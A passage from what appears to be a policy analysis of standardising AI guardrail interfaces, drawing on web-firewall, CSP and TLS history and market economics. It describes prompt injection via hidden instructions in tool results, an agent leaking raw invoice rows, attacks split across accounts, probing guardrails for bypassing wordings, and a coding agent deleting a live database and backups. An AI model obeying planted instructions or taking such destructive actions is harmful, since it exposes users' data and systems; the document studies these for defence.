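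The PCI Security Standards Council tried to correct the misunderstanding with *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008), which warns that installing a product doesn't guarantee compliance, because the business also has to position, configure and monitor it properly. It adds that a good review can protect an application at least as well as a firewall if the business fixes what the review finds before the application goes online. Ideally, a business would do both, but the council accepted that many couldn't afford to.

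The same document warns that untuned firewalls may raise false alarms and block large uploads, unusual cookies, and text in foreign languages or character sets. It also advises businesses to weigh the risk carefully before letting a firewall fail open, and to avoid long periods in that state. These warnings would apply almost word for word to an AI guardrail, but they include no error rates.

#### How version 4 changed the rule

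Version 4 of the standard requires businesses to have an automated product that continually detects and prevents web attacks, and no longer lets them do a review instead. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes r2* (2022) lists this as new requirement 6.4.2, which was optional until 31 March 2025 and is now compulsory.

There is a reasonable case for the change. The old option required a review only once a year and after significant changes, so a new attack could succeed in the months between reviews. An automated product checks every request as it arrives. Other parts of the standard require secure programming, vulnerability scans and prompt security patches, so a business with a firewall must still fix its software.

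The new requirement still sets no minimum detection rate. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires the product to be running, up to date where applicable, and producing audit logs. It must also either block attacks or raise an alert that someone investigates immediately. The assessor examines the settings and logs and interviews the staff responsible. An assessor could fail a firewall that plainly stops nothing, but the procedure doesn't include sending test attacks, so a firewall that misses a third of attacks could pass.

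A separate requirement partly makes up for this. Whenever a business changes its production systems, it must test that the change doesn't harm security. A business that replaced firewall A with firewall B would have to run this test, but it would decide how thorough to make it.

The number of sites with firewalls doesn't show how well those firewalls work. Zyte, a web-scraping company, identified 18 firewall vendors in its 2026 data and attributed 34.6% of the sites with a firewall to Cloudflare. It notes that hosting companies often bundle firewalls into their services, so many sites have one without choosing it. The vendor list also includes Varnish and an Amazon load balancer, which mainly deliver or distribute web traffic. Some of the sites may therefore have products that could filter attacks but aren't set up to do so.

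The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, firewall rules are readable patterns, so Fastly could translate them for a different engine, whereas much of a guardrail's policy is in a model's weights. Second, programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats a customer's text as a command. A business that buys a firewall instead is choosing weaker protection. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, so a company that buys a guardrail may not have a better option, apart from limiting what the model can do.

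### Content Security Policy: a standard that most sites configured badly

Suppose an attacker posts a product review on the shop's website with a hidden script in it. If the site fails to remove the script, it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page, where it could copy their card details. This attack is called cross-site scripting. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence, for when the site has made such a mistake. The site sends the browser a header like this one:

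```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' stats.example; object-src 'none'
```

The browser will then run scripts only from the shop's address and from `stats.example`, the address of an outside company that counts the shop's visitors. It will block the script in the review because that script is inline, meaning written directly into the page. The standard defines the header and how browsers must apply it, but each site writes its own policy.

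Many sites have inline scripts of their own, which such a policy would also block. The quickest fix is to add the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows all inline scripts, including the attacker's. The policy is still valid and browsers enforce it correctly, but it no longer protects against this attack.

#### The 2016 study

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured how often this happened. The researchers, who worked at Google, searched an index of about 106 billion pages from a billion hosts (named web servers such as `www.example.com`). About 1.68 million hosts had a policy, but many of the policies were copies, including one shared by more than 600,000 small Alibaba shops. Removing the duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies, which the researchers used software to test for known weaknesses, such as `unsafe-inline` or permission to load scripts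 from anywhere.

An attacker could get around 94.72% of the distinct policies. Some of these were in a test mode or served another purpose, but excluding them hardly changed the result. Of the 22,425 policies that did try to restrict scripts, 21,232 failed, and the software could not defeat the other 1,193. The policies gave 99.34% of hosts no protection against cross-site scripting.

Careful sites often failed too. The researchers found 2,437 policies without `unsafe-inline` or other obvious faults and could still bypass 51.05% of them, mostly because of the outside addresses they trusted. Some web services return a script that begins with whatever text the request contained. If `stats.example` has a service like this, an attacker can request a script that starts with a malicious command, and the browser will run it because the shop trusts that address. Of the 15 outside addresses that sites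 trusted most often, 14 had a similar weakness. The median policy listed 12 addresses, and an attacker needs only one weak address to bypass the policy.

These figures are probably too low, since the software checked for only some of the possible bypasses. They also come from a period when many sites were still adapting their code to CSP, so some of the weak policies may have been temporary.

The researchers proposed replacing the list of addresses with a nonce, a random value that the site generates for each page. The site puts the value in the header and on each of its own scripts, and the browser refuses any script without it. An attacker can't guess the value in advance. They also proposed the keyword `strict-dynamic`, which lets an approved script load others, so developers don't have to list them all.

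#### Ten years later

Adoption has grown steadily. Web Almanac found that the share of sites with a policy rose from 18.5% to 21.9% between its last two editions. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on daily crawls by its founder Scott Helme, counted about 1,400 sites with a policy in 2016 and 170,057 in June 2026, about 21% of the sites that responded.

Report URI found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of policies, while Web Almanac found it in 92%. The figures differ mainly because Web Almanac counts only policies that set rules for scripts, whereas Report URI counts them all. Many sites use CSP just to force encrypted connections or to stop other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Such a policy doesn't need `unsafe-inline`, but it doesn't stop the malicious review either. Report URI's figure therefore doesn't show that the other 53.2% of policies protect against script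 attacks.

The 92% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when a policy also has a nonce. About 20% of sites in Web Almanac's data use nonces. Even so, most policies that set rules for scripts appear to let an attacker's inline script run.

Sites keep `unsafe-inline` partly through carelessness, but also because they often depend on advertising or analytics scripts that they can't rewrite. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites research by Steffens and colleagues, who found that 86% of sites couldn't use CSP without the keyword because scripts on their pages added inline code. A shop that removed it without checking could break its checkout page, while leaving it in causes no visible problem.

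Report URI sells a service that helps with this, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. But its data supports its broader finding that settings improve fastest when a large provider changes the default. The number of sites sending a header that tells browsers where to report errors has risen from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021 now. About 97% of those headers point to Cloudflare, which switched the feature on for its customers. A hosting company can't remove `unsafe-inline` as easily, because it doesn't know which scripts each customer needs.

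CSP can work well for an organisation that puts in the effort. In HITB's *We Broke All CSPs and You Won't Believe What Happened Next*, the Google researchers report that `strict-dynamic` finally let them deploy an effective policy on Gmail, Photos and other products. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023. Other improvements at Google may have contributed, and the share could also have fallen because payments for other flaws rose. Still, a drop that large fits the view that CSP's problems were mostly in how sites used it.

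CSP has two advantages that a guardrail standard would lack. A browser can check definitively whether a script came from an allowed address, so every browser should apply a policy the same way. Sites also send their policies to every visitor, so researchers could test 26,011 policies without asking permission. Companies keep their guardrail settings private, so outside researchers could not tell if thousands of companies had set their thresholds too high to catch much.

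### TLS 1.3: how intermediaries froze a protocol

TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The browser's first message lists the versions and encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses from them. In theory, either side can upgrade on its own, because an old server can choose an older version when a browser offers a new one.

Security equipment between the two can disrupt this. Suppose a company releases a firewall in 2012 that inspects these opening messages, which travel unencrypted. All the traffic its engineers test has one of a few version numbers, so they program the firewall to drop anything else as faulty. Nobody notices for years, until a browser introduces a new version and the firewall cuts its connections. The browser worked yesterday and a rival browser still works, so the user blames the new version. The browser's developers may have to withdraw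 it, even though the firewall is at fault.

In February 2017, Google had to turn off TLS 1.3 in Chrome after proxies made by Blue Coat dropped connections that used it, leaving some schools' laptops unable to get online. Engineers call it ossification when a standard allows a change but equipment already in use makes the change impractical.

The designers of TLS 1.3 couldn't replace all that equipment, so they made the new version look like the old one. In the final standard, published in 2018:

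- The usual version field contains the number for TLS 1.2. The real version is in an extension, an extra field that older equipment generally ignores.
- The browser can send a made-up session number, which the server repeats. To equipment on the route, this looks like two TLS 1.2 systems resuming an earlier session.
- Both sides can send a message that used to announce the start of encryption. In TLS 1.3 it has no function.

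Disguising TLS 1.3 as an older version worked. Web Almanac reports that the use of TLS 1.3 is still rising while TLS 1.2 declines. In Report URI's June 2026 data, 44% of sites used a new kind of key exchange meant to resist quantum computers. It works only with TLS 1.3, so at least that share of sites must support TLS 1.3. However, every future version may have to keep the false version number and other leftovers.

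#### Keeping a protocol flexible with GREASE

To stop this from happening again, Google engineers developed GREASE, short for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility". It reserves a set of meaningless values, and Chrome adds a random selection of them to its opening messages. The standard already requires servers to ignore values they don't recognise, so only a faulty server fails. Its developers see the failure the first time they test with Chrome, when the fault is still easy to fix. Without GREASE, the fault might stay hidden for years, until a new feature needed a new value.

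GREASE protects only the parts of a message that it varies. A developer could also write an exception for the reserved values and still reject all other unknown values. GREASE can't repair equipment that is already in use.

Guardrail interfaces already show early signs of the same problem. For example, agentgateway errors when a "pass" reply contains extra fields. If many gateways worked this way, nobody could add a field for the guardrail's version without breaking them. To prevent this, guardrails could occasionally include a meaningless extra field in their replies, and gateways could do the same in their check calls.

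Unknown verdicts need a different rule. A server can safely ignore an encryption method it doesn't recognise because it can choose another from the list. But a guardrail might return "ask", meaning that a person must approve a refund, to a gateway that knows only "allow" and "block". If the gateway ignored the verdict, the refund would go through without approval. A standard should therefore require gateways to ignore unknown optional fields but to treat an unknown verdict as a failed check and block the action.

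This conflicts with the draft AISVS rule against unknown fields. The rule is useful because an attacker could hide instructions in an extra field. Deleting unknown fields before anything processes them would give most of that protection and leave room for new fields later.

Ossification should be less severe for guardrails than it was for TLS, because a shop usually controls its gateway and can ask its guardrail vendor for a fix, whereas Google couldn't update a school's proxy. The risk grows if one gateway or hosted service becomes so common that everyone else has to work around its faults.

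### The four cases compared

| Case | What became common | What stayed open | What followed | Main difference from AI guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAP | Messages between proxy and scanner | What to check and what counts as harmful | Widespread use by 2003; encryption later limited what proxies could read | Virus scanners mostly agree on what is malicious |
| Core Rule Set and PCI DSS | Detection rules; a duty to run an automated product | Thresholds, tuning and detection rates | Major vendors adopted the rules; the product became compulsory in 2025 | Rules are readable, and secure code can remove the flaw |
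| Content Security Policy | A header and how browsers apply it | Each site's policy | 94.72% of distinct policies easy to bypass in 2016; about 21% of sites have a policy now | Policies are public and have exact meanings |
| TLS 1.3 | An encrypted connection and how to agree on a version | How intermediaries treat unfamiliar messages | A disguise as TLS 1.2, then growing use | Gateway owners can usually fix their own equipment |

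The best-supported lesson is that adoption of a security standard is a poor measure of protection. The evidence from Content Security Policy is unusually strong, because researchers tested the policies in use and similar weaknesses still appear in later surveys. The payment-card evidence supports the same conclusion, but there is much less of it. Anyone who requires a standard guardrail interface should also require test results for the guardrail as the company has configured it.

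The other lesson is to test from the first version whether products can handle later additions. TLS had a written rule for handling unknown values, but widely used products violated it for years because nothing tested whether they followed it. Adding a few meaningless fields to a guardrail standard's conformance tests would take little work now, while most of the gateways that will use the standard have not been built yet.

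## Whether a common interface increases competition

If each pair of products needs its own connecting code, connecting every guardrail to every gateway in a market with 20 gateways and 40 guardrails takes 20 × 40 = 800 integrations. With one shared interface, each product implements it once, for a total of 20 + 40 = 60 implementations. The Model Context Protocol interceptor proposal makes the same argument for M clients and N kinds of middleware.

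The saving from a common interface matters most to newcomers. If a market has 40 guardrails and 20 gateways, and each integration costs $10,000, the maker of a new guardrail would have to spend $200,000 to reach every gateway's customers, or $10,000 with a common interface. A new gateway would save even more, because it would otherwise need 40 integrations to offer as much choice as its rivals.

In practice, nobody builds all 800. LiteLLM lists about 40 outside guardrails that work with its gateway, so its customers have plenty of choice today. Customers of smaller gateways have less choice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lack of standards makes safety tools slower and more expensive to deploy, particularly for developers who use open models, since most closed models come with some filters built in.

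The total of 60 also assumes that everyone agrees on one interface. If five interfaces remained in use, with each gateway supporting one and each guardrail supporting all five, the total would be 20 + 5 × 40 = 220. That is still far below 800, but guardrail makers would do nearly all the work, and the smallest of them might support only the most popular interface.

### Why small firms want compatibility and large ones may not

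*Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) studies markets where buyers combine compatible components, as they do with gateways and guardrails. Popular products are worth more in these markets. Suppose a company would pay $1,000 a month for a gateway, plus $10 for each guardrail that works with it. Gateway X works with 40 guardrails and gateway Y with five, so X is worth $1,400 to the company and Y $1,050. X can charge up to $350 more than Y without losing the sale. If a shared interface connects all 40 guardrails to both gateways, both are worth $1,400 and X can no longer charge the extra $350.

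An earlier model by Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describes this more generally. A customer's willingness to pay is

r + v(y)

where r is the value of the product itself and v(y) is the extra value from a network expected to have y users. If products are incompatible, y counts only one firm's customers. If they are compatible, it counts everyone's. In this model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs society more than it is worth. Taken together, firms have less incentive to make their products compatible than would be best for society.

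The model assumes that products differ only in their networks, which is a poor description of guardrails. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, has published its interface for anyone to use, but this does not necessarily contradict the model's prediction, because each guardrail maker that builds to the interface makes LiteLLM's gateway more valuable. A better test would be whether LiteLLM supported a neutral standard that brought the same guardrails to its rivals.

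Companies can fail to adopt a new standard even when all of them would gain from it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that companies unsure of one another's plans may each wait for someone else to move first. Guardrail and gateway makers each have little reason to support an interface that the other group's products don't use.

### How much of the switching cost is the interface

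A switching cost is what a customer spends to change suppliers, apart from the new supplier's price. Suppose two companies would each save $1,000 a month by moving from guardrail A to guardrail B. One uses its guardrail to judge medical advice, and the other only to mask phone numbers. The table gives invented costs for both.

| Cost of the switch | Medical advice, separate interfaces | Medical advice, common interface | Phone numbers, separate interfaces | Phone numbers, common interface |
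|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Retesting and new thresholds | $20,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contract and security review | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Alerts, dashboards and training | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $45,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Months to recover the cost | 45 | 36 | 12 | 3 |

The common interface cuts the first company's cost by a fifth and the second's by three quarters. SafePrompt's promise that customers can replace a vendor in an hour is therefore more realistic for a phone-number masker than for a guardrail that judges harm. Calibrating that kind of guardrail after a swap is probably the largest cost.

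A common interface can indirectly reduce the work of switching from guardrail A to guardrail B. A company that can connect B in an afternoon can run it alongside A and use the cases where they disagree to set new thresholds. LiteLLM also lets developers register an outside guardrail for their own team if an administrator approves. A small vendor can therefore start with one team's traffic without first persuading the whole company to drop A.

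Contracts and data location limit how much a common interface helps a company switch vendors. If the company has signed with A for three years, a cheaper connection to B saves it little until the contract ends. If it has to keep customers' messages in Europe, it can't use a hosted guardrail that runs only in the United States. Software that runs on the company's own machines avoids the location problem, and LiteLLM's list includes some, such as HiddenLayer's. According to Agent Security Index, Lasso Security told buyers in September that its new guardrail engine runs on ordinary processors, which would make self-hosting cheaper.

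Switching costs can encourage small-scale entry while discouraging sellers from pursuing one another's existing customers, according to Farrell and Klemperer, two economists who favour policies that promote compatibility. A seller with captive customers would rather keep its prices high than cut them to win new customers, which leaves the new customers to entrants. Many companies are still buying their first guardrail. Once most have one, newcomers will have to win customers from rivals, and switching costs will matter more.

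### Who controls the interface

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe four ways to make products work together, and the guardrail industry is trying all of them:

- Companies adopt a design independently until it becomes common, as is happening with LiteLLM's interface.
- They negotiate a standard, as the MCP interceptors group is doing.
- They follow a leader, as vendors do when they build to Anthropic's hooks.
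- They use converters, such as Mozilla.ai's adapters.

Vendors can adopt a leader's interface quickly because they don't have to agree on a design, but the leader can also change it alone. If LiteLLM added a required field, dozens of guardrail makers would have to update their products. A large vendor might do this in a day, but one with three engineers might take a month and could lose customers in the meantime.

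LiteLLM also competes with some of the vendors that use its interface, because it offers its own checks for leaked secrets, tool permissions and sensitive data. As in the bleach example, only code inside the gateway can read the customer's question when checking a reply. LiteLLM may have chosen this design for purely technical reasons, but a gateway that sells its own guardrails has less incentive to fix a gap that affects only outside ones.

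The company behind LiteLLM has limited power over the interface, because unhappy users could copy the public code and keep the old version, and guardrail makers could support a rival gateway's format. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) notes that users may prefer competing, incompatible products to a standard that a monopolist owns. Several guardrail interfaces may therefore be better for buyers than one controlled by a single company, especially while converters between them are easy to build.

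NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026, combines open software with the company's own hardware. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its two parts. OpenShell, an open-source program, runs AI agents in isolation and checks their outgoing requests against a policy. Sentry, an optional watchdog, runs on a separate NVIDIA chip and can stop an agent within milliseconds, according to NVIDIA. The software is free. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it works best on NVIDIA's processors but also runs on Intel's.

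A rival could build on OpenShell, but a customer who wants Sentry has to buy NVIDIA's chip. In one NVIDIA system, that chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model (NVIDIA, 2026). This improves security because an agent can't bypass the check, but it also gives NVIDIA control over a point that every check has to pass through.

More than 100 organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are "working with" the platform, which could mean anything from a trial to full use. On 1 December, NVIDIA named ten adopters of OpenShell, including CrowdStrike and IBM. It also announced that CrowdStrike, Cisco, Fortinet and others had run their safety models faster on another NVIDIA product. NVIDIA could therefore profit from the guardrail market whichever vendor succeeds, which gives it a reason to keep the software open and less reason to make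 Sentry work on competitors' chips.

### Cloud providers with their own guardrails

Amazon, Microsoft and Google would both gain and lose from a common interface. They could sell their guardrails to customers of any gateway, and Amazon's and Google's guardrails already work with other companies' models. But a customer who runs models on Amazon's cloud could more easily use another company's guardrail.

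Cloud providers would probably gain overall, because their advantages are mostly in costs that the interface doesn't change. A company that already uses Amazon's cloud has a contract with Amazon and has completed a security review of it. The company's data can stay where it is, and the guardrail appears on the same monthly bill. In the first example in the table, choosing the cloud provider's guardrail would save the company the $10,000 cost of a contract and security review, slightly more than the $9,000 that the common interface saves.

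Cloud providers can also reserve features for their own platforms. Agent Security Index reports that Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan the results of some tools, but only for agents built on Microsoft's Foundry service, where the feature is in preview. A common interface with a field for tool results would help outside guardrails offer the same scanning, if Microsoft let Foundry send them the results.

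### The market in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents. It marked 42 as open source and 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company, and some have both labels. Ownership of the 17 guardrails is more concentrated than these totals suggest. Six have the acquired label, and another eight belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare, Akamai, Fortinet, NVIDIA and Meta. The other three are NeuralTrust, Lasso and Vigil, and Vigil's developers last updated its code in January 2024. That leaves two active independent products in the category, although the index lists other independent vendors, such as Pillar Security, under different headings.

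Several of the purchases took place within about a year:

| Company bought | Buyer | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million (estimate) |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Not given |
| Aim | Cato Networks | Not given |
| Apex | Tenable | Not given |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Not given |
| Fiddler and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike (planned) | $495 million together |

The first four come from Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*, and the fifth comes from SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). CrowdStrike announced in November that it planned to acquire Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Fiddler accounts for about four fifths of the price, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

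Check Point bought Lakera. Check Point (2025) announced the agreement and quoted Lakera's chief executive on joining the company, and Agent Security Index now lists the product under Check Point's name. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard* wrongly names Cisco as the buyer.

Investors are still funding independent companies. In September, HiddenLayer raised $100 million (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). AIR Security, which sells a firewall for AI agents, launched publicly the same day with $50 million in funding (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Lasso announced $30 million that week. The prospect of selling to a larger company may partly explain why founders and investors enter the market, so acquisitions can encourage entry as well as reduce the number of independent sellers.

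These deals aren't evidence for or against the claim about competition, because the industry has no common interface yet. But they do affect how much a common interface could increase competition. LiteLLM already lists a CrowdStrike guardrail, and Fiddler supports LiteLLM's generic interface. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase of Fiddler, a customer who switched between the two would still be paying the same company. But a common interface would make it easier for customers to leave if their vendor were sold and the new owner raised prices or dropped the product.

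### Buyers who can't judge quality

Suppose two guardrails pass the same conformance test, but one costs $1.00 per 1,000 checks and the other $0.40. A company that runs a million checks a day would save $600 a day with the cheaper one. The saving appears on the next invoice, but if the cheaper guardrail misses more attacks, the company might not find out for months. If most buyers choose on price, a vendor that spends more on a better model will lose sales and may cut that spending. Some businesses that bought firewalls for compliance also chose largely on price.

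Vendors' own figures don't solve the problem. Check Point reports a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5% for Lakera, but its announcement doesn't name a test set, so a buyer can't compare these rates with another vendor's. François and colleagues add that some hosted services don't return probability scores, so outsiders can't calculate common measures of accuracy across thresholds. Converters can also make products look more comparable than they are. Lakera's service returns one of several confidence levels, which Mozilla.ai's adapter converts to numbers from 0.2 to 1.0. These numbers look like another guardrail's scores, but they only rank Lakera's own findings.

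Buyers find product quality hard to judge with or without a common interface, but a shared interface could help companies that do their own tests by making it easier to run two products on the same messages. Most smaller companies won't do their own tests, so they need somebody else's results. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft for review, could help because it covers many kinds of product, from independent guardrails to controls built into an agent platform. A tester could apply it to both a cloud provider's bundled guardrail and a start-up's separate one.

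Buyers' difficulty in judging quality is therefore a weak reason to keep interfaces incompatible, since incompatibility mostly protects vendors from comparison.

### The cost of certification

Certification could also favour large firms. If a certificate costs $50,000 and every new version needs one, a vendor that releases four versions a year pays $200,000. This is 20% of revenue for a vendor with $1 million in annual sales and 0.2% for one with $100 million. The small vendor might release fewer updates to save money, which would leave its customers exposed to new attacks for longer.

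A standard doesn't have to involve a certification fee. A computer can check the format of a guardrail's replies in minutes, so a standards body could publish the tests and let vendors post their own results. Buyers could repeat the tests before buying. Independent detection tests cost more because people have to write and label new examples, but buyers or insurers could share that cost. The fee would still be a problem if large customers insisted on a certificate from a particular laboratory.

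### When many companies share one guardrail

Easy switching could also reduce the number of guardrails in use. If one product is clearly the best, a common interface lets customers move to it quickly, and the extra traffic may help its maker find new attacks and improve the product further. Lakera, a guardrail maker, has drawn on more than 80 million attack prompts, many from a public game in which people try to trick an AI system. A start-up would lack that data even if its product worked with every gateway.

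Suppose 100 companies each use a guardrail that misses 5% of attacks. In one market, they all use the same guardrail. In the other, they are split evenly among ten guardrails that miss attacks independently of one another. An attacker sends one new attack to all 100 companies.

| | One shared guardrail | Ten independent guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies where it gets through | 5 | 5 |
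| Chance that it gets through somewhere | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that it gets through at 50 or more companies | 5% | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Chance that it gets through at all 100 | 5% | Practically zero |

If companies share one guardrail instead of using different but equally reliable ones, the average number of companies affected by an attack is the same, and the chance that any company is affected is lower. But when the shared guardrail fails, every company using it is exposed. That is worse if the total harm grows faster than the number of companies affected, for example if the attack steals passwords that work across several of them.

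The shared guardrail looks even worse if the attacker can buy access to one guardrail and try different wordings until one gets through. In the first market, that wording works at all 100 companies. In the second, it works at the ten companies that use the same guardrail and, on average, at 5% of the other 90, for a total of 14.5.

Real guardrails won't be fully independent. Two products trained on the same public attacks, or built on the same language model, may miss many of the same messages. Buyers who want variety therefore need to compare which errors the products make as well as who owns them.

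A common interface can also reduce the problem. A company can send risky actions, such as refunds, to two guardrails and block them if either objects. If each guardrail misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, the pair would miss 0.25%. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair would block about 2%, which may be acceptable for refunds but annoying for ordinary questions. The company can also replace a guardrail quickly when attackers find a way past it. The gateway's default probably has a strong effect on whether companies use these options, since many will keep whichever guardrail comes switched on.

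### Rules that could help

| Concern | Rule | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| One company changes the interface alone | Public proposals, a vote, and a year of support for the old version | A popular gateway can ignore the standard |
| A company demands royalties once everyone uses the interface | Contributors promise free use of any patents the standard needs | Patents held by companies that didn't contribute |
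| A gateway favours its own guardrails | The gateway gives outside guardrails the same fields as its own | Lower prices for a bundled guardrail |
| Certification favours large firms | Free public tests and self-published results | False results, unless someone checks them |
| Buyers choose the cheapest conforming product | Separate conformance marks from detection results, and publish both | Buyers who read only the price |
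| Many companies share one guardrail's errors | Support for two guardrails at once, with no preselected default | Guardrails with the same weaknesses |

If each member company has one vote in the standards body, a security company could gain votes by buying other members. The body should therefore count companies with the same owner as one member and limit how many committee seats they can hold.

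Change control and patent promises are the most urgent because they are easiest to obtain before an interface becomes popular. A gateway company that still needs guardrail makers to adopt its interface has a reason to give up some control. Once hundreds of customers depend on the interface, the company can refuse, and guardrail makers must accept its terms or lose access to those customers. Rules against shared errors can wait because a buyer can add a second guardrail at any time, if the interface allows it.

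## Whether a common interface entrenches a minimal notion of safety

A common interface would give companies more guardrails to choose from, but those guardrails would all receive the same fields and return the same kinds of verdict. If the fields leave out what a guardrail needs to detect some kind of harm, every conforming product is likely to miss it. The worry that this would fix a narrow idea of safety in place rests on four premises:

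1. A common interface favours harms that show in a single message.
2. Buyers and regulators treat conformance to the interface as safety.
3. Money and attention move to the harms that the interface covers.
4. Products already in use make the interface slow to change.

### Harms that show in a single message

Current products mostly support the first premise. SafePrompt's proposal reduces the main answer to a value called `safe`, and LiteLLM leaves out the customer's question when it sends a reply for checking. The guardrails are often narrow too. In a comparison of about 20 content filters, last updated in April 2025, François and colleagues found that most were built for English text chats.

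Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on records of AI agents at work. Some monitors judged the content of the conversation and others judged what the agent did. When a tool result contained a hidden instruction, the action monitors scored 0.99 and the content monitors scored 0.52. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful record above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The guard models in the test had no category for an agent that obeys a hidden instruction. Newer guard models built for agents may do better.

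However, a shared format can cover more than one message. The Agent Control Standard, for example, already links the checks in a session. Four cases show how much extra fields could do.

The first is harm spread over many harmless messages. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Following a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a guardrail that receives only this request has no reason to block it.

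Extra fields could carry the missing information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It caught 69 of 80 violations of this kind, but only 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. Blocking on its warnings cut one agent's completed violations from 52 in 120 attacks to six, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. A check call could include the same information:

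```json
{"tool_call": "send_file",
 "file": "report.csv",
 "recipient": "auditor",
 "data_origin": ["raw_invoice_rows"],
 "user_limit": "summary totals only"}
```

A running total could similarly expose three $9,999 transfers made in place of one $30,000 transfer, an example from François and colleagues. But the gateway would have to record every relevant step. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, their monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations.

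An attacker can also spread the work over separate sessions or accounts. Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks without the full context. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling evidence from many accounts helps catch such attacks, though the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Including an account identifier in each check call would let a guardrail vendor pool evidence, but would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. The identifier wouldn't help if the attacker used a different company's service for each step.

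The second case is a harmless-looking command with an irreversible effect. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, let a single call delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

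Deleting a volume can be routine in a test system, so the command alone doesn't show how much damage it will do. Extra fields could record whether the data is live and whether the deletion can be undone, and the gateway could then require human approval. But those fields have to be filled in correctly, and a developer who believed the backups were stored elsewhere would have marked the deletion as reversible. The fields also don't help if the agent bypasses the gateway and contacts the hosting company directly.

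Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such calls no longer bypass its deletion delay. The delay is better protection than a field, because it works whether or not a guardrail checks the call.

Unfair treatment is harder to represent as a field in the interface. Suppose the shop's assistant grants 60% of refund requests written in fluent English but 45% of equally good ones written in broken English. Each refusal is polite and cites a real rule. A gap this large could easily be chance with 20 requests in each group, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000 in each. The unfairness is in the pattern of decisions, so no single check call can detect it. In their survey of safety tools, François and colleagues list test datasets and evaluation tools for bias, but no filter for live traffic.

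Decision records could help if they showed whether the customer got the refund. An auditor would still need to know which group each customer belonged to, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The auditor could avoid this problem by sending the assistant pairs of complaints that differ only in the name or style of English.

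The last case is a dangerous capability that no message reveals. Brown and colleagues note that language models can now find thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. If the shop's model can do this but customers ask only about parcels, nothing in the traffic shows it. A check call could name the model's version and link to its developer's test report, and a guardrail could block an attempt to use the capability. But a check call can't detect the capability itself, so someone has to test the model for it, preferably before release.

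### When conformance stands in for safety

Better fields would largely deal with the first two cases, but the other two need evidence from elsewhere. Buyers and regulators may not look for that evidence if they assume that a conforming product is safe.

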